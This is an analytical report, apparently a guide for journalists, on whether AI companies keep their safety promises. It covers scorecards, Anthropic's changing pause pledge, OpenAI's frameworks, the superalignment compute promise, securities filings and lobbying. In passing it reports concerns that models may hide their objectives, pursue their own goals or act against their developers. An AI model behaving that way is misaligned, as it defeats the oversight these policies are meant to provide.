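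The Future of Life Institute gave the reviewers a short description of each grade but no fixed weights for the indicators. In governance, for example, a C means "basic accountability mechanisms; limited clarity or inconsistent application". The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. The table follows the institute's two-page scorecard, on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The last column comes from the full report.

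| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

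The highest grade for existential safety, meaning readiness for the extreme risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is a D+. The Future of Life Institute wrote on its web page that "no company exceeds C-", which is true but suggests a higher top grade. The full report also mistakenly gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ in one place. The C on the scorecard fits the other grades, which the institute seems to have rounded down. For instance, Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although it is closer to the 2.7 of a B-.

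The grade for existential safety is more relevant to testing an extinction warning than the overall grade, which is the one headlines are most likely to report. Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, and Anthropic's overall C+ owes a good deal to its B+ for sharing information. The existential safety grade covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

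A low grade does not necessarily mean that a company is ignoring the danger, because the reviewers graded against an absolute standard that may be impossible for anyone to meet yet. When the previous edition came out, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said he wanted proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). A company could work hard on the problem for years and still fail by that measure. But anyone who believes the warnings has reason to want a very demanding standard.

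The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the letter grades, because a company can answer them. For example, they noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined. These controlled experiments measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Amodei warned Congress about biological weapons, so it is fair to ask Anthropic why it did not run one on that model. The company may have run trials on other models or prefer other tests, and either would be a reasonable reply.

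### Reassuring words and other conduct

The Future of Life Institute concluded, as one of its main findings, that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, "leadership's reassuring public messaging diverges from commercial conduct and ...". These messages seem to be reassuring about the companies' intentions rather than about the technology. The reviewers contrasted what Hassabis tells the public with Google's behavior in politics, which one of them called "largely uncooperative on policy". They also contrasted Musk's personal support for a California AI safety bill with xAI's silence on most policy questions.

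The case against Hassabis is weaker than the case against Musk. Hassabis runs a laboratory inside a much larger company and may have little say over what Google tells legislators. He could be sincere, and the gap could reflect a disagreement between Google and its laboratory. Musk leads xAI and could change its policy positions.

That finding does not include Anthropic, but the institute's staff made a similar charge in the evidence they prepared on the company. They wrote that its public warnings had sharpened while its promises to act alone had weakened. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

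### How far to trust the grades

The institute campaigns on the risks it grades, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction.

The campaigning could affect the grades in less obvious ways. The reviewers worked from the staff's evidence, some of which included conclusions. The section on Anthropic's public warnings, for instance, opens with the judgment that "leadership conviction and corporate commitment have begun to move in opposite directions". A reviewer who read this before grading might well have reached the same view without it, but nobody can now tell. Two of the 37 indicators also measure cooperation with the institute itself: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 call to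 prohibit superintelligence, which is one of the institute's own projects.

None of this makes the grades wrong, and anyone can check the institute's evidence, which it published with links. But the individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's D+ came from reviewers who agreed or from some who gave a B and others who gave an F. Readers should also ignore very small differences, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

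The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may raise a company's grade by supplying evidence that the public record lacks. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used the survey to share details of their whistleblowing policies. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition in which it stopped answering, but that may not be why it fell, because reviewers also penalized it over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children.

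Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies like itself that release open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with whatever safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is also risky. The objection to the method is partly valid, because one indicator rewards companies for preventing customers from training the safeguards out of a model, and a developer has little power to do that after releasing the weights. But a company with open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral has not published one.

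### Why OpenAI can score both 83 percent and a C

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear on both scorecards and do far better on the first. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had documented the steps it promised, while the institute's panel judged how good the company's practices were. Both results can hold because a company can document every step it promised and still be unready for the dangers it describes.

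Anyone can recheck a yes-or-no score, because the criteria and the evidence are public, but a company can raise its score by publishing a few more pages. Expert graders can tell a serious program from a token one and can consider lawsuits and accidents, but another panel might give different grades. Neither the yes-or-no scorers nor the experts could look inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

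Both scorecards are also aging. The evidence for the first ends in December 2024, and the evidence for the second predates the promises companies made in September 2026. In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the July edition. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, also updated its ratings in July. AI Lab Watch, another tracker the institute drew on, had not updated since September 2025.

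### The Seoul promise

The promise to publish a safety framework requires hardly any judgment to score, because a company either published one by the deadline or did not. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments, among other things, that they would publish these frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also made what amounts to a pause pledge, promising not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

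That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". That description could fit a company that missed one component or one that did nothing, so the announcement is hard to interpret without details for each company.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, simply lists which companies have published a policy. In December 2025 it included ten of the original 16 signers. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. It also included Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which were not among the 16. By February 2025 the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,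 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed additional signers, so anyone reporting a share of companies should say which group they counted.

The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none either. They may deserve criticism for that, but they did not break a promise, because they had never signed.

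Z.ai's broken promise is more relevant than Mistral's to whether companies act on their warnings. Z.ai's chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, yet the company has not published a document that it promised to two governments and that would take little effort to write. Mistral has not kept the promise either, but its leaders play down the danger, so its conduct is at least consistent with what they say. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because they work under a different regulatory system. That may explain why DeepSeek did not make the promise, but it is a weaker excuse for Z.ai, which did.

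Publishing a framework fulfills only the easier part of the promise. The institute lists Anthropic's framework as published and "substantially implemented", but the implementation rating comes from Anthropic's answer to the survey. Readers can quickly confirm that the framework exists, but not that Anthropic follows it.

### Lists of contradictions

Campaigners often collect contradictions instead of scoring promises. ControlAI lists four for Amodei and five for Altman. Three of Altman's five begin with his warning of "lights out for all of us". Two of those three are almost identical, and both present his later prediction that AI as capable as people would "change the world much less than we think" as contradicting it. He may deserve criticism for changing his forecast, but he didn't break a promise by doing so.

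A more basic problem is selection bias, which arises when the way someone chooses cases favors one conclusion. A list of contradictions leaves out the promises a company kept, so its length is a poor measure of the company's reliability. Famous companies also attract more scrutiny. In the White House scores, OpenAI met more indicators than any other company, missing five while Apple missed 26. But a campaigner who watched OpenAI closely and Apple hardly at all might list five failures for OpenAI and two for Apple, and readers would conclude that OpenAI was less reliable.

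A company's own account of its promises is biased in its favor. Anthropic maintains a web page that lists its commitments alongside the actions it has taken to meet them. Wang and colleagues recommended this format to other companies because it helps outsiders know where to look, but did not accept the page as proof that Anthropic had met their criteria.

Lists from campaigners and companies are both good sources of leads. An entry on a one-sided list can be correct, and a reporter who checks it against the original statement may have a sound story. The reporter should then look up the company's other promises from the same time, including those it kept. Reporting both can take as little as one sentence. A fair one about OpenAI might be: "By the end of 2024 the company had published evidence of meeting 25 of 30 indicators drawn from its promises to the White House, but no evidence of a program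 to detect insider threats."

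## Comparing old and new versions of safety policies

A scorecard records whether a company was keeping its promises on a particular date. It can miss a company that rewrites a promise before it becomes hard to keep. That company hasn't broken its promise in the usual sense, and a reporter who writes that it has may need to issue a correction. But the rewriting can be as revealing as a broken promise, and it is easy to document if both versions are on record.

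Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its log of policy changes that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which broke the rule (Anthropic 2026). It also extended the interval to six months. A five-month gap would have broken the old rule but is allowed under the new one. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which may well be true. But a scorer who read only the newer policy would not learn that the rule had been stricter.

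### How to compare two versions

The first step is to collect every dated version, including the minor ones. Anthropic makes this fairly easy. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and posted redlines, copies that mark what changed, for some of them. It lists no redline for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two biggest rewrites, so an analyst has to compare those by hand.

Companies can also edit a web page without announcing it, so saving copies is worthwhile. Automated trackers help, but someone has to read what they flag. On August 11, 2026, the tracker ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a document about legal compliance, but only a promoted article on the same page had changed.

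The next step is to compare the clauses about stopping. A change from "will" to "may" or "would consider" matters more than pages of new text about process, as does a new condition about competitors or a change in who decides whether a model is too dangerous. The danger level that triggers a pause also needs checking, because a company can weaken its pledge by raising that level without changing the pledge's wording. The last step is to compare the date of each change with the company's model releases and test results, because a company has more to explain if it relaxes a rule just as a model is about to trigger it than if it does so years ahead.

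### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic (2023) built its first policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are numbered sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic promised to stop if it could build a more capable model before it could put the matching safeguards in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the pledge to stop as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

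| Version | Decisive words on stopping | What Anthropic wrote about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling" or delay release whenever safeguards lag behind | Other companies' dangerous models do not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer goes ahead without equivalent ones |
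| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Anthropic sets out safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations; in others, "we would strongly consider pausing" | The two situations are that Anthropic has a clear lead, or that all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

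Anthropic gave a close race against a careless competitor as its reason for rewriting the policy, but neither situation in the last row covers that case. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. Both delay promises also apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The 2023 pledge to pause had a much lower threshold, applying to models at ASL-3 and above.

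The exception for competitors began to widen before 2026. In the first version, Anthropic ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. By May 2025, a footnote said Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if any developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The policy's changelog covers every version but omits this exception, so finding such changes requires comparing the full texts.

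Going by the text alone, Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026 rather than breaking it, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The best evidence for their view is what Anthropic's staff told people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, an Anthropic insider conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." A commenter replied that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Such assurances would be separate promises, and a reporter could ask whether any of them are in writing.

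The insider also argued that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That accurately describes the 2025 footnote, but it is a poor description of the 2023 version, which concerned a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe rather than an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards.

### When the changes came

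On at least two occasions, Anthropic changed its rules shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May. It said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. However, the same update partly served the old promise's purpose by describing a new weapons-related ability that would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3.

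The second change, on May 14, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It no longer required Anthropic to prevent theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. All of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2 that day, so the company relaxed the standard within about two weeks before having to meet it. Anthropic argued that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to bypass the public model's safeguards than to steal the weights, and that few employees could steal them. The argument is reasonable, but given the timing, readers should want evidence beyond the company's own statements.

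The timing of version 3.0 looks worse at first than it does on inspection. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached one of the policy's danger thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out that ability was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which no longer included that threshold.

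But crossing the threshold would probably not have forced a pause. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security, which it already had, and to make a written case that it had contained the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, and version 3.0 requires such reports regularly. The thresholds that could have forced a pause were higher ones, for which Anthropic had not yet worked out the safeguards. Anthropic therefore withdrew its pledge before learning what it would have to give up to keep it.

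### What grew stricter

Some of Anthropic's rules have become more demanding. Since February 2026 it has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether safeguards were adequate. They still do, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve their case for going ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, gained the power in April 2026 to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

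At least one of Anthropic's nonbinding roadmap goals has also produced results. In February, the company set a deadline of January 1, 2027, to build a system that could find ways around its bioweapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6. Anthropic assessed its own system, but it used the outsiders' findings from April to September as the benchmark.

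Other changes made a policy stricter in one respect and looser in another. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that help create new biological or chemical weapons. Previously a model only had to give significant help to a capable team. Now it must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder to reach. But the weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than "far beyond" it. In a July update, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports, but it now guarantees access to the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

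Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has become harder for outsiders to check. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware with better methods, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was two years of that growth in a single year, roughly 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Since July 2026 the threshold has depended partly on Anthropic's own estimate of how fast progress would be without AI's help. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating, the company would not count the threshold as crossed.

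### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI introduced its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and published version 2 on April 15, 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. This exception is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which did not require the other developer to have released anything.

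Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. In the first version, the top danger level for persuasion was a model whose output was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, an argument Mowshowitz called "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Removing persuasion is relevant to the extinction warnings because a model that could talk people into almost anything would be much harder to control.

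OpenAI made parts of its policy stricter, promising to publish reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' abilities. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reviewer welcomed the new attention to models that might act against OpenAI while its own staff use them. The reviewer mainly objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company could keep such a promise with very weak evidence that its safeguards work.

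In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. The first signs pointed toward stricter rules, although a company could also use a rewrite at this point to weaken them. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues certain kinds of frontier training. An analyst should check whether the revised framework commits OpenAI to this documentation, and whether reaching the Critical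 level still has the same consequences.

The main evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause is an accusation by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers in July 2026. The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing and said it was unclear who at the company could halt a release without top executives' agreement. It also credited the company with extending its framework to cover manipulation (a danger OpenAI had dropped), misaligned models, and models used internally.

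Meta's new framework gave more detail about how the company identifies risks and added provisions on loss of control. The institute's published recommendations for Meta do not mention pausing, which makes the charge against Meta the hardest to assess. Until someone compares the old and new clauses, an evidence table should record the charge against both companies as the reviewers' judgment.

### Learning or retreat

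The reviewers accused the four companies of a "moving goalpost" and said the practice had undermined safety frameworks generally. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's policy, which allows for releasing a dangerous model if rivals' models are dangerous too but does not include a plan to do so.

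Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Larger laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". An executive also told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing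 development*.

A company that changes a promise because it has learned something should be able to name what it didn't know when it made the promise, and the change should fit the problem it found. The ambiguity of Anthropic's thresholds meets the first condition but not the second. Version 2.2 already dealt with unclear results by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, and Anthropic says it did so. As the company also pointed out, ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic's own pause should depend on its rivals.

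The difficulty of the safeguards is a weak reason by itself for changing a pause pledge, because the pledge is meant for when the safeguards aren't ready. It becomes a good reason only when combined with the claim that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Anthropic knew about that danger in 2023 and decided then that it was no excuse. But it could not have known how little governments would do in the meantime, which is a real change in circumstances.

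Whether a lone pause would backfire depends on who is close behind and how careful they are. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its two nearest rivals in the institute's index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored only a little below it. The argument is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor like Anthropic releases a dangerous model, and Anthropic's promises weaken if a competitor like OpenAI is careless. Such conditions could also make companies more careful, because Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them have strong safeguards, but a single careless company close to the frontier is enough to cancel that promise.

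The redesigned tests and reports seem mostly to reflect lessons from experience. The conditional pause looks more like a retreat, although Anthropic announced it openly and may be right that a lone pause would do little good. A company can also still stop under a weaker pledge. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model to strengthen safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Under the 2023 policy, though, outsiders could have worked out in advance roughly when Anthropic had to stop, and complained if it didn't.

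## Following money, staff, lobbying and military contracts

Companies write their safety policies for the public, and they also produce records for investors, election officials, legislators and customers such as the Pentagon. False statements in some of these records can lead to lawsuits or fines, so the records are a useful check on what executives say in essays and interviews. But each record serves its own purpose and can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of sincerity.

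| Record | Where to find it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing figures | Company posts, job advertisements, author lists on research papers, former employees | Whether safety work grows as fast as the company | Companies choose what counts as safety |
| Securities filings | The Securities and Exchange Commission's online database | Business plans, spending commitments, who controls the company | Lawyers list remote dangers to avoid lawsuits |
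| Lobbying reports and letters | Federal and state disclosure databases, legislative committees' analyses of bills | Which bills a company worked on and what changes it wanted | Federal reports need not say which side a company took, and a trade group may do the opposing for it |
| Campaign finance reports | The Federal Election Commission and its state counterparts | Who gave money, and which candidates it helped or hurt | Some groups hide their donors, and an executive's gift is not the company's |
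| Government contracts | Freedom of information requests and lawsuits | What a company agreed to build, and on what terms | Officials black out passages, drafts can pass for final versions, and terms do not show actual use |

### The share that goes to safety

Amodei's claim that Anthropic devotes "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks is hard to check from financial accounts. American accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not to list safety research separately. The few published figures are old, and most measure something slightly different.

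Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2024 that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their estimate covers the whole field, including universities, and companies don't publish everything they work on.

The best-known staffing figure for a single company comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told *Fortune* in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that about 16 remained. This count comes from one former employee, is more than two years old, and leaves out people who work on the safety of current products.

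The share of staff who work on safety depends heavily on which jobs are counted. In an invented example, a company has 4,000 employees. Sixty study how to control AI far more capable than people. Another 140 test current models for dangerous abilities or study how they work internally, 300 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 500 enforce the rules for customers and protect the company's computers. The company could truthfully say that 1.5, 5, 12.5 or 25 percent of its staff work on safety, depending on how many of these groups it counts.

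Computing power raises the same problem. OpenAI's new monitoring of its own models added about 20 percent to its computing needs in 2026. If the company counted all of that computing as safety work, monitoring alone would make up about 17 percent (20 ÷ 120) of the new total, even if OpenAI did no research on controlling superintelligence.

Companies have commercial reasons to make models follow instructions and to keep their agents from hacking strangers, so the narrowest category is the most informative about whether they are acting on an extinction warning. A reporter can ask for the figure in each category over several years, with the definitions held fixed, because a trend is harder for a company to embellish than a single percentage.

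### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, which was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Some of Kahn's sources may have been Leike's colleagues, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. But Leike made his complaint under his own name, and as a leader of the team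 he was in a position to know how much compute it received.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the 2023 supply was 100 units, OpenAI owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. Once its supply had grown to 1,000 units, all 20 would have been 2 percent of it. Kahn's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get equal amounts each year or most of it near the end.

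OpenAI could therefore argue that it has until July 2027 to devote the promised amount to the problem, through other teams. That argument would be weak, because after ten months it closed the team it had created for this work. A careful entry in the evidence table would record that OpenAI dissolved the team, that insiders reported a large shortfall, and that the company's wording did not specify a yearly amount. The shortfall is more damaging because the promised amount was a shrinking share of the company's resources as it grew.

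### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if the document omits important facts or makes false statements, so a company whose staff talk openly about extinction has a legal reason to repeat the warning there, whether or not its leaders believe it.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that the risk section takes up 93 pages of Anthropic's 335-page filing. The risk section for SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, takes up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words,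 so length is a poor measure of alarm. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary problems such as losing key staff.

The section's statements about catastrophe are more useful, because a reader can compare them with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. The table draws on the passages quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) and on Mowshowitz's close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Hubinger's views come from Shultz's *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (2026) and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

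| Subject | Public statements | The filing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that exists "within our organization" |
| Control | Hubinger: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" | Models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" |
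| Recursive self-improvement | Hubinger names it as the source of the danger he fears | It is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it, by Mowshowitz's reading |
| Slowing down | Amodei: companies must slow down | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators by itself, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does, by Mowshowitz's reading |

On the first two subjects, Anthropic gave investors roughly the same message as the public, in flatter language. It warned that insurers might not have enough money to cover an AI catastrophe. Mowshowitz, however, thought that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and made Anthropic sound less willing to pay for safety than it is. A company has an obvious incentive to play down these subjects to investors. The brief treatment of existential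 risk also suggests that the public warnings are not simply a sales pitch, since a company that thought talk of extinction raised its value would presumably have put more of it in the prospectus.

The third row is much harder to reconcile with the warnings. Anthropic's head of alignment science fears recursive self-improvement, and the company tells shareholders that it needs to achieve it before its rivals do. The race defense can apply here, but the filing describes the penalty for falling behind as lost business. Both reasons may be true, and both would lead to the same conduct, so the filing cannot show which one the company is acting on.

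The financial pages are relevant to Anthropic's 2023 promise to remain able to afford a pause. According to Mowshowitz, the company now has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. It may still be able to afford a pause, because the payments presumably fall due over many years and it could use the computers to serve customers while it stopped training new models. A reporter could ask which payments Anthropic would still owe if it stopped training for a year, and whether any contract would let it postpone them.

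The registration statement also shows who could make the company stop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. A single share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can check the chief executive but has less power over the founders as a group.

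The October version is preliminary, and Anthropic must amend it before the sale. An analyst can compare the versions, as with safety policies, and should first check for changes to the passages about slowing down.

### What the companies asked legislators for

A chief executive can support regulation in general at no cost. A specific bill would bind the company, so its position on that bill is better evidence. The record of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of whose leaders have called for regulation, looks like this:

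| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models; the governor vetoed it | Opposed it and argued that the federal government should set such rules | Asked for changes in July; wrote in August that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" |
| California's SB 53 (2025), a narrower law on transparency; the governor signed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules as enough | Endorsed it three weeks before he signed |
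| New York's RAISE Act, which passed in June 2025; the governor signed an amended version in December | Expressed support at the signing and called for a federal law | Took no position when it passed, though a co-founder called it too broad; expressed support at the signing |
| Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for them in March | Opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state rules in June |

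Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Musk personally supported it. Meta's opposition was consistent with its leaders' view of the danger, but Google's was inconsistent with its own view if Hassabis's warnings represent the company. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules is reasonable, since fifty sets of state rules could be costly and contradictory. It would be more persuasive if the company had pushed equally hard for a federal law equivalent to SB 1047. Instead, in 2025 Altman turned against the federal licensing he had once urged.

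Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is harder to interpret, because a company that offers to support a bill if legislators amend it may be trying to rescue the bill or to weaken it. ControlAI accuses Amodei of lobbying against testing and auditing in California and of wanting companies to face fines only after a catastrophe. The accusation has some basis, since Anthropic asked legislators in its July letter to drop most of the enforcement that would come before any harm and to rely on the threat of lawsuits afterward. But the accusation omits the August letter, in which Anthropic leaned toward the amended bill while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the company's endorsement of SB 53.

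Karpf argues that Amodei has consistently called for regulation only "of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage". SB 53 fits that description fairly well, since it made other companies publish the kind of safety framework that Anthropic already had. Endorsing the bill therefore committed Anthropic to little that was new, though it may still have helped the bill pass. Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state rules is better evidence that it acts on its warnings, because the ban would have freed both Anthropic and its competitors from future state laws. Support for a law that made Anthropic do something expensive that it was not already doing would be stronger evidence still.

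### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices, an unusual look at what the company was asking for in private. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms.

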